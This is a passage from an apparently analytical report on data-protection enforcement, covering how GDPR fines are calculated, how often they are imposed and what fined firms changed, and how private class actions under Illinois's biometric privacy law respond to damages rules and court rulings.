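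The rule on group turnover can punish a conglomerate heavily for a minor product. Suppose a group with a turnover of €10 billion makes €500,000 a year in profit from a scoring tool. If the group thinks the tool is lawful but sees a 1% yearly chance that an authority will disagree and fine it €60 million, the expected fine is €600,000 a year. That exceeds the profit, so the group should withdraw the tool. A small competitor selling a similar tool would keep it on the market because its fine would be much smaller. Customers could lose out if the conglomerate's tool is better or fairer.

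Counting only the subsidiary's revenue would probably be worse, since any group could then put its riskiest software in a company with almost no sales. The ILVA approach is a reasonable compromise because using the group's turnover prevents this, while the authority can still impose a smaller fine for a minor product. The EDPB's method fits poorly with this approach because it factors the group's size directly into the starting amount.

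Authorities could instead start from the revenue that the violation affected. The European Commission bases cartel fines on sales of the product concerned. This method would work for a vendor that sells an unlawful scoring tool, but an employer that ranks its own applicants with such a tool only lowers its costs and makes no sales from it.

For such employers, the best base for the fine is probably the money they saved, which Article 83 already lets authorities consider. An authority could estimate the savings, divide them by a rough enforcement probability, add a margin for error, and use turnover only to check that the firm can pay. If the chance of enforcement were 5%, the staffing agency and the multinational would each be fined at least €1.2 million. The agency might need years to pay, while the multinational would face a far smaller fine than it does now.

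## GDPR fines in practice: how often they come and what firms change

An authority that sets a fine by dividing what a firm saves by breaking the rules by the probability of enforcement has to know that probability, but no European body publishes an estimate of it. The available figures are counts of fines, complaints and orders. European authorities impose thousands of data protection fines a year, but most are small, and a handful of technology companies owe most of the money.

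### How the counts differ

The fines that national authorities report to the EDPB add up to 2,161, worth €1.16 billion, in one year, based on the country figures in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The law firm CMS collects published decisions instead. Its *Numbers and Figures* (2026) lists 2,685 fines worth €6.11 billion from 2018 to 1 March 2026, only 440 more than the edition a year earlier, so its database seems to include about a fifth of all fines. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the real number of cases is likely to be significantly higher.

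DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts the total since 2018 at €7.1 billion. Most of the difference from CMS's total is a €746 million fine that Luxembourg's authority imposed on Amazon in 2021. In March 2026, after DLA Piper had finished its survey, a court annulled the fine because the authority had not assessed whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, as Darapaneni and colleagues explain. CMS has removed the fine from its total.

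The official figures are imperfect too. DLA Piper reports a Dutch fine of €2.7 million against a credit agency in 2025, but the EDPB's total for the Netherlands that year is only €1.2 million. The French figures include fines under separate rules on cookies.

### Most fines are small

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
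| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €133 million |
| 24 others | 518 | €34.6 million | €67,000 |
| All | 2,161 | €1.16 billion | €537,000 |

Three cases account for about 87% of the total fined in 2025. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million, and France fined Google €325 million and the clothing retailer SHEIN €150 million, according to *Cookies and tracking devices*, a page by the French data protection authority, CNIL. Without these cases, the average fine that year was about €72,000.

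The EDPB doesn't give a median fine for Europe, but it must be far below the average. Slovakia, Romania, Bulgaria, Slovenia, Hungary and Austria imposed 43% of the fines, and the average fine in each was €10,000 or less. Spain also fines many private individuals, often over security cameras. The median is probably a few thousand euros, around a hundredth of the average.

Fines since 2018 are just as concentrated. The ten largest in CMS's database make up 69% of the total, and Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp account for 45%.

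### How often a complaint ends in a fine

The best-known estimate of how often GDPR cases end in a fine comes from *Data Protection Day* (2025) by noyb, an Austrian campaign group that files privacy complaints. Based on EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023, the rate was only 1.3%, counting both complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves. It was 6.84% in Slovakia, 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands.

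This rate differs from the enforcement probability. Some complaints are unfounded, and one fine can settle many complaints, so a firm that broke the law faces a higher chance of a fine once somebody complains. But most violations probably never lead to a complaint. If a quarter of cases involve a real violation, and one violation in twenty leads to a case, the chance of a fine is 5.2% for a violator that an authority looks at and 0.26% for violators in general. Authorities may also count complaints differently, and one that registers every angry email as a complaint will have a low rate even if it is strict.

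Even a 1.3% chance of a fine would deter some firms. Suppose a firm must spend €60,000 a year on human review to comply, and that violating the rules leads to one case a year. The fine would have to exceed €4.6 million to make the firm comply. With a fine of €72,000, the expected fine is only about €940 a year. But a multinational with a turnover of €10 billion might owe €60 million under the EDPB's method, so its expected fine would be €780,000 and it would comply. At the Dutch rate of 0.03%, its expected fine would fall to €18,000, and it would save money by ignoring the rules.

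The country matters because the authority where a company has its main EU base usually leads cross-border cases, and many large technology companies have theirs in Ireland. According to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*, 83% of cross-border complaints to the Irish authority ended in an "amicable resolution", which may satisfy the person who complained but doesn't necessarily help anyone else. The campaign group's report, *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), counted 159 enforcement measures in EU-level cases by late 2022, of which 64% were reprimands and 28 were fines.

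Data protection authorities blame a lack of resources for how few fines they issue, and the vast majority told the EDPB (2023) that they didn't have enough. noyb replies that the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% between 2020 and 2024 without a significant increase in fines. Both claims can be true, because some authorities prefer advice and reprimands and could spend extra money on those.

noyb says its litigation led to almost 40% of the total value of GDPR fines that authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023. A large company's chance of facing enforcement therefore depends partly on whether this one small organization takes an interest in it. A mid-sized employer with a biased hiring tool is unlikely to attract its attention.

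### Fines for automated decisions

Few GDPR fines concern automated decisions. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, the delivery company that runs the Glovo app in Italy. Foodinho calculated an "excellence score" for each rider, based mostly on delivery rates and on feedback from customers and businesses, with negative feedback counting for more than positive, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms*. A program called Jarvis then assigned orders automatically, using data such as each rider's location and vehicle.

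In 2021 the Garante found that Foodinho hadn't properly explained the system to riders or made sure that its ratings were correct. Riders also couldn't challenge the algorithm's decisions, including decisions to exclude them from orders, as the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported. This breached Article 22(3), the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions. The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million, taking into account its poor cooperation and the 19,000 riders affected. The company had 60 days to start making changes and another 90 to finish revising its algorithms, according to the regulator's announcement, which PogoWasRight (2021) republished.

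In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million in a case that by then covered over 35,000 riders. Until August 2023 the app tracked riders' locations even when they were off duty and had closed it, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* again lists Article 22(3) among the provisions breached. The Garante also repeated a 2021 order that Foodinho prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

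Foodinho made some changes between the two fines. According to the Garante's second decision (2024), the company stopped using facial recognition to check riders' identities in July 2022, and the off-duty tracking ended a year later. We can't attribute either change to the first fine. The more important problem was the lack of safeguards against automated decisions, which the Garante found again three years later, so the first fine and order evidently didn't solve it.

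Foodinho's fine rose only from about €137 per rider in 2021 to €143 in 2024, although regulators are supposed to treat an earlier violation as a reason to raise the fine. Glovo's majority owner, Delivery Hero, has revenue of around €10 billion a year, so the 2024 fine was about 0.05% of the group's turnover. It still ranked 71st among the 3,059 fines in the tracker.

The second investigation began after a news story, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024), an Italian professional news site. Investigators also found that the app was sending riders' movements to undisclosed third parties. They found this by analyzing the app's network traffic, and activists had found it independently, according to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*. Most authorities are unlikely to analyze network traffic for every complaint.

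The Garante also fined the delivery company Deliveroo €2.5 million in 2021 for collecting too much data about its riders and breaching transparency rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection supervisory authority fines two food delivery companies* (2021). Deliveroo recorded each rider's location every 12 seconds and kept the records for six months. The Garante ordered it to correct the violations, partly by giving riders accurate information (Willkie, 2021). Both accounts date from the month of the announcement, so they don't cover what Deliveroo did next.

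In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to adequately explain, when customers with good credit asked, why its software had rejected their credit card applications. The fine was not for using software to make the decisions. The authority said the company had improved how it handled such requests, and it reduced the fine because the company cooperated.

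The Dutch data protection authority fined the credit agency Experian €2.7 million. DLA Piper reports that consumers had complained about being refused credit or asked for large deposits without being told that a credit score was the reason. Experian had collected the data without adequately informing people or having a sufficient legal basis. The authority had also issued two orders, backed by further penalties, that required Experian to end the violations. Experian has since stopped selling credit reports in the Netherlands, a far bigger change than a fine of that size would normally produce. Either the orders or the prospect of having to run the business lawfully could explain it.

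The 2023 SCHUFA ruling involved no fine. The applicant had taken Hesse's data protection authority to court because it declined to act on her complaint, and the German court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22. The ruling could affect more decisions than any of the fines, since it extends Article 22 to credit agencies whose scores largely determine what lenders do. A lender could still avoid the ruling's effect by giving the score less weight, or by claiming to do so.

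| Case | Fine | Share of group revenue | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodinho, 2021 | €2.6 million | Unknown | Too little to avoid a second fine |
| Deliveroo, 2021 | €2.5 million | About 0.2% | Unknown |
| Foodinho, 2024 | €5 million | About 0.05% | Had already ended off-duty tracking |
| Hamburg, 2025 | €492,000 | Unknown (company unnamed) | Handling of requests for explanations |
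| Experian, 2025 | €2.7 million | About 0.04% | Stopped selling Dutch credit reports |
| Uber, 2026 | €825 million | About 2% | Ended the violations, method undisclosed |

The revenue shares are approximate and based on each group's worldwide revenue. Uber's fine is far larger than the others. If it survives the appeal, it will be a better test of whether a fine of a few percent of revenue changes automated decisions.

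### Google's cookie button

The clearest change after a fine was to cookie banners. The CNIL announced a €150 million fine against Google in January 2022 because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. It gave Google three months to fix this, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In April 2022 Google began adding a "reject all" button, first on YouTube in France and later across Europe.

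The timing makes it hard to believe that Google would have added the button then without pressure from the CNIL. But the fine may not have been decisive, because the order set a deadline and told Google exactly what to change. Adding a button was also much easier than, for example, rebuilding an algorithm that assigns work. Google did not become generally compliant, since the CNIL later penalized it for showing advertisements among users' Gmail messages without their consent.

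Smaller websites changed too, most without paying a fine. CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) describes a six-month transition period followed by 125 online checks, which led to 94 orders to comply. CNIL closed those cases after the websites fixed the problems. It imposed only eight cookie fines between 2020 and 2022, totaling €421 million.

The CNIL also monitored the 1,000 most popular websites in France. Between January 2021 and August 2022, the share that placed more than six third-party cookies before the visitor had made any choice fell from 24% to 12%, and the share that placed none rose from 20% to 29%. These are large changes, but the CNIL had no comparison group, and it was issuing guidance, orders and fines in the same period. A French official told MLex, a regulatory news service, that the rate at which users refuse cookies clearly changed after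 the guidance and the first sanctions, but this doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Meta's legal arguments

Meta changed its legal argument more readily than its business. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a contract. Meta argued that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for targeted advertising. In January 2023, Ireland's data protection authority rejected this argument, fined Meta €390 million and ordered it to comply with the GDPR. The fine was roughly 0.35% of Meta's revenue for the previous year.

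In April 2023 Meta switched its legal basis to "legitimate interests", which does not require consent. Later that year the EDPB told the Irish authority to act against Meta's use of either contract or legitimate interests as a legal basis. In November Meta began asking European users either to consent to targeted advertising or to pay for a subscription without it.

Users gained a new choice, but it may make little difference to how many of them Meta tracks. According to DLA Piper, an Austrian court found that nearly all readers consented when the newspaper *Der Standard* offered a similar choice. The court treated this as a sign of undue pressure and ruled the consent invalid. Meta's fine and the later orders came close together, so we can't tell how Meta would have responded to the fine alone.

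### Orders to stop or change

An order can take away the benefit of a violation, whereas a fine only adds a cost, so an order would work even on the staffing agency that found a €45,000 fine cheaper than human review. An order also makes further enforcement against that firm more likely, because the authority now knows what to check. According to the EDPB, fines are typical when firms ignore earlier orders.

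Authorities often use orders, warnings and reprimands. Spain's authority reported 774 decisions using its corrective powers in 2022, and noyb counted 378 Spanish fines that year. If both figures cover the same kinds of cases, about half of the decisions didn't involve a fine. Counting only fines would therefore greatly understate the chance that an authority intervenes.

The Foodinho case shows the weakness of orders. The authority has to check that the company obeyed, which is harder with a scoring algorithm than with a cookie banner.

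An order can also lose its force when the law changes. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. In July the European Commission approved a new framework for such transfers, which gave Meta a legal basis to continue them.

Warnings from an organization without legal powers seem to work less well than the CNIL's orders, though the CNIL dealt with different websites and applied its own standard of compliance. In 2021 noyb sent 516 companies draft complaints about their cookie banners, and 422 still had violations at the deadline. Companies fixed 42% of the individual violations within 30 days. In a later round they fixed only 24% within 60 days, according to noyb's *Final round of “One Trust” cookie banners*, which describes the remaining companies as hopeless cases.

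### Effects on firms that nobody fined

In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would influence its decision-makers towards more compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organizations. Similarly, when an American paper mill was fined, neighboring mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. But the survey responses are opinions, and the respondents' jobs depend on companies taking the GDPR seriously. They may also overestimate how many colleagues hear about a typical fine of a few thousand euros.

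The cookie campaign offers some evidence of how firms behave in practice. By the time noyb prepared its second round of complaints, so many websites had improved without hearing from it that it had to scan them all again. noyb's *More Cookie Banners to go* suggests that makers of banner software may have told their customers about the complaints. One of them, OneTrust, also changed its default settings. The same route could work for hiring software, because one vendor can change a tool that hundreds of employers use. noyb notes that authorities including the CNIL were enforcing the rules at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to its complaints.

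A GDPR fine may cost a listed company more than the amount it pays. Across 25 announcements of GDPR fines, the companies' shares lost about 1% of their value on average within three days, and this loss was almost always much larger than the fine. A 1% loss, which is €100 million for a company worth €10 billion, could make even a modest fine worth avoiding. But the sample is small, and investors might have been reacting to the violation itself or to the prospect of lawsuits. Private companies and small subsidiaries wouldn't face this pressure in the same way.

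### Fines and the GDPR itself

Much of the seemingly relevant research measures the effect of the GDPR as a whole rather than of its fines. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compared European and American visitors to websites based outside the EU. After the law took effect, the sites used about 1.9 fewer trackers for European visitors than the trend for Americans would predict. Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity* describes research in which companies subject to the GDPR suffered fewer data breaches in the long term. These results suggest that the law changed how companies behaved, but they may have been responding to the new duties, publicity, customers' demands or the threat of fines.

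*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of a fine. It covers 1,104 websites based outside the EU around the time of the CNIL's first large fine against Google, €50 million in January 2019. After the fine, traffic from EU users fell by a further 5.1% relative to traffic from other users. The paper states that this doesn't prove the fine caused the drop, because the analysis covers a single event and doesn't account for trends that might already have differed between the two groups. The study also measures visits, which don't show whether the sites obeyed the law.

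Research on GDPR fines has mostly examined the fines themselves rather than their effects. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that fines were the most studied topic. Some of the papers it covers compare the fines that different countries impose for the same violation, and others use machine learning to predict the amounts. The CNIL (2025) explains that effects are harder to measure because researchers need a policy that has had time to take full effect and a credible estimate of what would have happened without it, and that precise figures are unlikely.

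No causal study shows how GDPR fines affect automated decisions, and none compares fined firms with similar unfined firms that use such systems. The best evidence is a few case histories in which a fine, an order and public attention came together. Authorities could produce better evidence by choosing at random which firms to inspect, as in Gujarat, and checking later whether the uninspected firms had changed. They would have to publish what the firms did afterwards as well as the fines.

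## How the right to sue works under Illinois's biometric privacy law

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), private lawyers bring the cases and earn money when they succeed. Higher damages make more suits worth bringing, so the size of the penalty helps determine the probability of enforcement. By contrast, most European data protection authorities say they don't have enough resources, and every new GDPR case adds to their workload.

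### Duties and damages

The Illinois General Assembly noted that a stolen fingerprint, unlike a stolen social security number, can't be changed. A company must give notice and get a written release before it collects biometric data. Once it has the data, it must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data, store the data with reasonable care, and destroy it when it has served its purpose or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The company may not sell the data, and it may pass the data on without consent only in a few situations, such as when a court has issued a warrant.

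An employer can breach several of these duties with one fingerprint time clock. If it never asked for releases, has no published policy and sends the prints to the clock's manufacturer, its workers may have separate claims over the collection, the disclosure and the missing policy.

Statutory damages are at most $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and the court can also order the company to stop violating the law. A single $1,000 claim would rarely justify a lawsuit, so lawyers usually bring class actions, in which one plaintiff represents everybody in the same position.

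Lawyers filed fewer than five BIPA cases a year on average between 2009 and 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements* (2024), which examines more than 100 settlements.

### When a lawyer will sue

A class-action lawyer typically takes a share of whatever the defendant pays, and earns nothing if the case fails. A suit is worth filing when

K < s × w × R

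where K is what the suit costs the lawyer, s is the lawyer's share, w is the chance that the defendant pays, and R is the amount it would pay. K includes the income the lawyer gives up by not working on other cases.

Suppose an employer has fingerprinted 1,000 workers without releases. Bloomberg Law found a median workplace settlement of $900 per class member, so the settlement, R, is $900,000. *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (Harger 2023), a study for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found that lawyers typically receive 20% to 40% of a settlement. If the lawyer's share is 30% and the chance of payment is 50%, the expected fee is $135,000. A lawyer who expects to spend $75,000 on the case will file it.

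If settlements fell to $300 per person, the expected fee would be $45,000 and no lawyer would sue. If there is a 10% chance that a worker mentions the clock to a lawyer, then at $900 per person the enforcement probability is 5% and the employer's expected penalty is $45,000. At $300 per person, the expected penalty is zero because nobody brings the case, whereas a model with a fixed enforcement probability would give an expected penalty of $15,000.

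The change would be more gradual across many employers because their workforces vary widely in size. With these numbers, a suit covers its costs at 556 workers when settlements are $900 per person, and at 1,667 when they are $300. Cutting the payment by two-thirds therefore makes it unprofitable to sue employers between those two sizes.

A public agency has no comparable reason to respond to higher penalties. If New York City raised its maximum fine for unaudited hiring tools tenfold, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection would still have the same number of investigators.

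The model predicts too few suits against small employers. Some classes in Bloomberg Law's data have fewer than 100 members, which would mean an expected fee of under $13,500 in the example. Lawyers must be able to bring some cases cheaply, perhaps by reusing an old complaint and settling early. They can also ask a court to make the defendant pay their fees, which helps when the class is small and the violation is easy to prove.

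A lawyer who follows this calculation picks cases by their value rather than the harm done. An employer that collects 5,000 fingerprints without releases but guards them well is a better target than one that leaks the prints of 40 workers.

### Three rulings that made suits more valuable

The first major ruling came in January 2019. Six Flags, which runs amusement parks, had taken a 14-year-old boy's fingerprint for a season pass, and his mother sued. The company argued that the boy had suffered no actual harm. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, the Illinois Supreme Court held that violating the law's requirements was enough to sue (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025, *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*). The ruling left statutory damages unchanged, but it raised the chance of winning almost every case and made cases cheaper to bring, because lawyers no longer had to show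 that an unauthorized fingerprint scan had cost someone money.

In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* (2023), the court gave people five years to sue instead of one. That made classes larger, especially where staff turnover is high. An employer that always has 1,000 workers and replaces 400 of them each year will have employed about 1,400 people in the past year and 3,000 in the past five.

The third ruling was the Illinois Supreme Court's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023). Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant. The company required employees to scan their fingerprints to open their pay stubs and computers, and an outside vendor checked each scan. Cothron said the company didn't ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect. White Castle replied that she had sued too late because her claim arose with her first scan in 2008.

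The judges held, by four votes to three, that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission to the vendor. They reasoned that the system has to capture the fingerprint each time to compare it with the stored print. The dissenting judges thought a person loses control of a fingerprint only once. They argued that you can tell someone your middle name many times but disclose it to them only once.

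Wieber, Swanson and colleagues (2023) explained in *Illinois Supreme Court Decision in White Castle* that the deadline for suing restarts each day a worker clocks in with a fingerprint. The ruling also meant that damages could grow with every scan.

### What White Castle could have owed

White Castle estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion if Cothron represented as many as 9,500 current and former workers. That is about $1.8 million per worker, or roughly 1,800 violations at $1,000 each. A worker would reach that total in about 900 scans if every scan was both an unlawful collection and an unlawful disclosure.

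Restaurant Business' *White Castle says recent court decision could cost chain $17B* cites an estimate that the chain had US sales of $626 million in 2021. The table compares several ways of calculating what the chain might pay.

| Basis | Amount | Share of one year's US sales |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan, by the company's estimate | Over $17 billion | Over 2,700% |
| $5,000 per worker | $47.5 million | 7.6% |
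| $1,000 per worker | $9.5 million | 1.5% |
| Average workplace settlement after the ruling, $1,049 per person | $10 million | 1.6% |

The last row is an estimate for a class of this size, based on Bloomberg Law's average. It is less than a thousandth of the $17 billion, and very close to the total if each worker received a single $1,000 award.

After the ruling, settlements rose much less than theoretical damages did. The average workplace settlement increased 25%, from $838 to $1,049 per person, and the share of settlements above $1,000 per person rose from 34% to 46%. The increase in settlements may partly reflect differences between the cases that settled before and after the ruling.

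One reason is that a company that sells $626 million worth of food a year can't pay $17 billion. The court had also observed that damages under BIPA appear to be discretionary, and found no sign that the legislature wanted awards that would destroy a business. A plaintiff's lawyer who refused a reasonable settlement could therefore win at trial and still have a judge cut the award.

BNSF Railway required truck drivers to register their fingerprints at its rail yards. In October 2022, in the first BIPA case to reach a verdict, a jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations and awarded $5,000 for each, or $228 million in total. The judge later vacated the award, and in 2024 BNSF settled for $75 million, about $1,600 per registration.

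For the plaintiff's lawyer, R is the amount a company would actually pay, which is usually far below the legal maximum. Multiplying that maximum adds little to R if the company already could not afford it.

### The 2024 amendment

The judges in the White Castle case suggested that the legislature reconsider damages, and it amended the law. Since August 2, 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method owes that person at most one recovery for the collection. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment also allows electronic signatures, which makes complying slightly easier.

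The amendment can allow more than one award per person, though some people describe it as a cap of one. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026) point out in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* that different collection methods and different recipients may each lead to a separate award. An employer that scans a worker's fingerprints with one clock and sends them to two vendors could owe the worker $3,000 for negligence, with $1,000 for the collection and $1,000 for each recipient. The amendment also doesn't expressly limit damages for lacking a destruction policy, profiting from the data or storing it carelessly.

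One drawback is that an employer that has already scanned its workers unlawfully owes nothing more for scanning the same people again. A federal appeals court warned in 2021 that companies would have little reason to start complying if later violations had no consequences. Employers still have some incentive to comply, because each new worker adds another potential $1,000 to $5,000 and a court can order the company to stop. The five-year period for suing also doesn't run out while the scanning continues.

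### Pending cases and Clay v. Union Pacific

The legislators didn't specify whether the amendment covered pending lawsuits, and trial judges disagreed. One federal judge ruled in November 2024 that it did, then changed her mind four months later. Several others decided that it applied only to new violations.

The question reached the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, in three cases about fingerprint or hand scans. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said that Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 per scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million, compared with $5,000 under the amendment. At the hearing, one judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change," according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

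The label mattered because, under Illinois law, a change to people's rights and duties normally applies only to the future, while a change to remedies can apply to pending cases. On April 1, 2026, the court held that the amendment changed only the remedy. The legislature had put it in the section on damages and had not changed the companies' duties. The judges also rejected the argument that the amendment took away money already owed to the plaintiffs. *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) explains that the court read the White Castle ruling as deciding only when a claim arises, not how many awards a person must receive. If judges have discretion over damages, nobody was guaranteed $7.5 million.

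The decision binds federal trial courts in Illinois but not state courts. Several state courts had already decided that the amendment didn't cover older cases, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. Duffy and colleagues note that Illinois's higher courts could still disagree with the Seventh Circuit.

The lower damages may also push some cases out of federal court and into state courts, which don't have to follow the ruling. Federal judges can often hear a claim under state law only if more than $75,000 is at stake, or more than $5 million for many class actions, and a driver with a $5,000 claim is far below the first threshold. If state courts let people claim for every scan made before August 2024, the five-year limit would allow such suits until August 2029. WilmerHale calculated that date in its *Year in Review*, before the decision.

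### What happened to filings

The law firm Duane Morris, which defends companies in these cases, counts new BIPA class actions each year. Legal Newsline (2026) reported its figures.

| Year | New class actions |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Under 60 |
| 2019–2021 | Over 300 each year |
| 2022 | 362 |
| 2023 | 417 |
| 2024 | 427 |
| 2025 | 150 |

The number fell by 65% in 2025. Legal Newsline mistakenly reported 185% because it divided the drop by the 2025 total instead of the 2024 total.

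The jump in suits in 2019 is the best evidence for the model. Harger's count, from a different database, went from 9 suits in 2018 to 134 in 2019 and 209 in 2020. Fensom and colleagues counted only federal cases and found 12 in 2018 and 173 in 2020. The totals differ between the databases, but the timing is consistent. Since *Rosenbach* didn't raise the damages for a violation, lawyers must have been responding to better odds, lower costs, or the publicity around the ruling. Once a few firms had shown that the cases paid, others probably copied them.

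The two rulings in 2023 had a much smaller effect. Potential damages for a worker with a fingerprint clock rose by a factor of hundreds, but filings rose by only 15% that year and 2% the next. This is roughly what the model predicts if lawyers base their decisions on likely settlements, which had risen by about a quarter. Part of the increase may have been a recovery from the pandemic. Fensom and colleagues found that federal suits by workers declined after 2020, probably because of remote work and touchless technology, and rose again in 2023.

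### Why filings fell in 2025

In its report, Duane Morris largely attributes the fall to the amendment and describes plaintiffs' lawyers as moving from BIPA to "potentially more lucrative statutory schemes." The timing fits, and the amendment is a useful test because it cut damages while barely changing companies' duties.

But the amendment probably isn't the whole explanation. If it had only undone the effect of the White Castle ruling, filings should have returned to about 362, their 2022 level, but they fell to 150. The comparison isn't exact, because lawyers in 2022 may have hoped for damages per scan, which the amendment ruled out for the future. Still, it would be odd for losing the right to damages per scan to cut filings by 65% when gaining it had raised them by only 15%.

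The sharp drop in filings in 2025 is more puzzling given the law at the time. The Seventh Circuit hadn't yet ruled, and most federal judges who had considered the question thought the amendment didn't cover older violations, so a lawyer who filed in 2025 over scans from 2022 could still threaten the employer with damages for every scan. The drop suggests that lawyers expected the courts to change course, or that something else was reducing the supply of good cases.

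Better compliance could have reduced litigation. White Castle, for example, had begun asking for consent in 2018. Under the five-year limit, an employer that got releases from all its staff in early 2019, just after *Rosenbach*, would have been safe from suits over its earlier scans by early 2024. Many old claims may therefore have expired at about the time the amendment took effect, regardless of the change in law.

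Lawyers may also have run out of employers worth suing. They filed more than 2,100 class actions between 2019 and 2024, probably against the largest and most obvious employers first. The remaining employers would tend to have fewer workers, which makes a suit less likely to cover its cost. It's hard to say how many are left because no public register lists the Illinois employers that use biometric clocks.

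Other laws became more attractive to lawyers at the same time. Illinois's Genetic Information Privacy Act allows damages of $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for a willful one. Lawyers had brought only a handful of cases under it in 25 years, then brought about 40 in 2023. Forty suits wouldn't make up for the drop of 277 in BIPA suits in 2025, but the number of genetic privacy suits may have grown since. A move to other laws fits the model, because lawyers have less reason to spend time on a BIPA case when they have better opportunities elsewhere. In that case, the amendment and the rival law would both have reduced BIPA filings, since lawyers compare what the two kinds of case pay.

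A rush to file before the amendment took effect could have exaggerated the drop as well, by moving suits from 2025 into the first half of 2024. Monthly figures would show whether this happened. It would also help to separate time-clock cases from those in which a company scanned each person only once. The amendment did not change the damages for a single scan, so if single-scan suits fell just as sharply, something else must have caused their decline. WilmerHale expected lawyers to turn towards large classes of people scanned only once.

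Settlements are weaker evidence of the amendment's effect. Duane Morris reports that they fell 34%, from about $206 million in 2024 to $136.6 million in 2025. One large deal can account for a change of that size, since BNSF's $75 million settlement was larger than the decline. Most cases that settled in 2025 had also probably begun before the amendment. BIPA settlements fell less than other US privacy class-action settlements, which dropped by about 60% that year.

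The decision in Clay's case may reduce settlements further. Maatman and colleagues at Duane Morris expect it to strengthen defendants in negotiations and discourage new suits. But large cases are continuing. A federal judge has since allowed a class action against Universal Intermodal, one of the three defendants in the appeal, according to Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*. Apple also failed to stop a class action over face scans in its Photos app, Bilyk reported in June (*Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*, 2026). Even at one $1,000 award each, a class of 100,000 people could receive up to $100 million.

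### Who gets sued

Most defendants are employers with time clocks. Harger examined 677 state and federal cases found in November 2022 and concluded that about 88% were disputes over biometric timekeeping. Fensom and colleagues, economists at the consultancy Analysis Group, studied 909 federal cases filed between January 2015 and September 2024 and found that workers brought 58% of them and consumers 42%.

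The difference comes largely from the courts each study covers. Fensom and colleagues left out state courts, where suits by Illinois workers against Illinois employers usually stay. Federal courts get more of the cases against national technology companies. Bloomberg Law's figure falls in between, with 78% of settlements coming from workplace cases.

In the federal cases, 83% of workers' suits involved fingerprints and 84% of consumers' suits involved face scans. Manufacturing and retail together accounted for 44% of federal cases. Of the 240 manufacturing cases, 100 were in computer equipment, mostly against companies that make biometric technology. Kronos, which supplies time clocks, agreed to pay $15.3 million to workers who had used its clocks at work. Courts disagree about how far such suppliers are liable, but a supplier that faces suits over hundreds of workplaces has a strong reason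 to make its customers collect releases. New York's hiring law, by contrast, doesn't make the vendor responsible for the bias audit.

Employers are attractive targets for lawsuits. Workers know they use the clock, the payroll lists everybody in the class, and it is easy to check whether an employer has signed releases. Workers may also be more willing to sue because, as Fensom and colleagues suggest, they often can't refuse the scan, while consumers can usually choose not to use an app. Settlements are also higher, with a median of $900 per person compared with $207 in consumer cases.

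Consumer cases involve less money per class member than workplace cases, but their classes are much larger, with a median of about 63,450 members compared with 777. Multiplying the median class size by the median amount per member gives a rough value of $13 million for a typical consumer case and $700,000 for a typical workplace case. A lawyer would prefer the consumer case, but far fewer companies scan tens of thousands of customers than use biometric time clocks.

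Harger argues that lawyers benefit most, because law firms earned an average of $11.5 million each in the consumer settlements she studied, while individuals received an average of $506. The comparison is a little unfair, since the fee pays for representing a whole class and the $506 is one person's share. If lawyers take 20% to 40% of the fund, the claimants together usually get more than the lawyers do. Her figures do show that consumers who never file a claim get nothing, and according to court documents, the median share of class members who file is only 9%.

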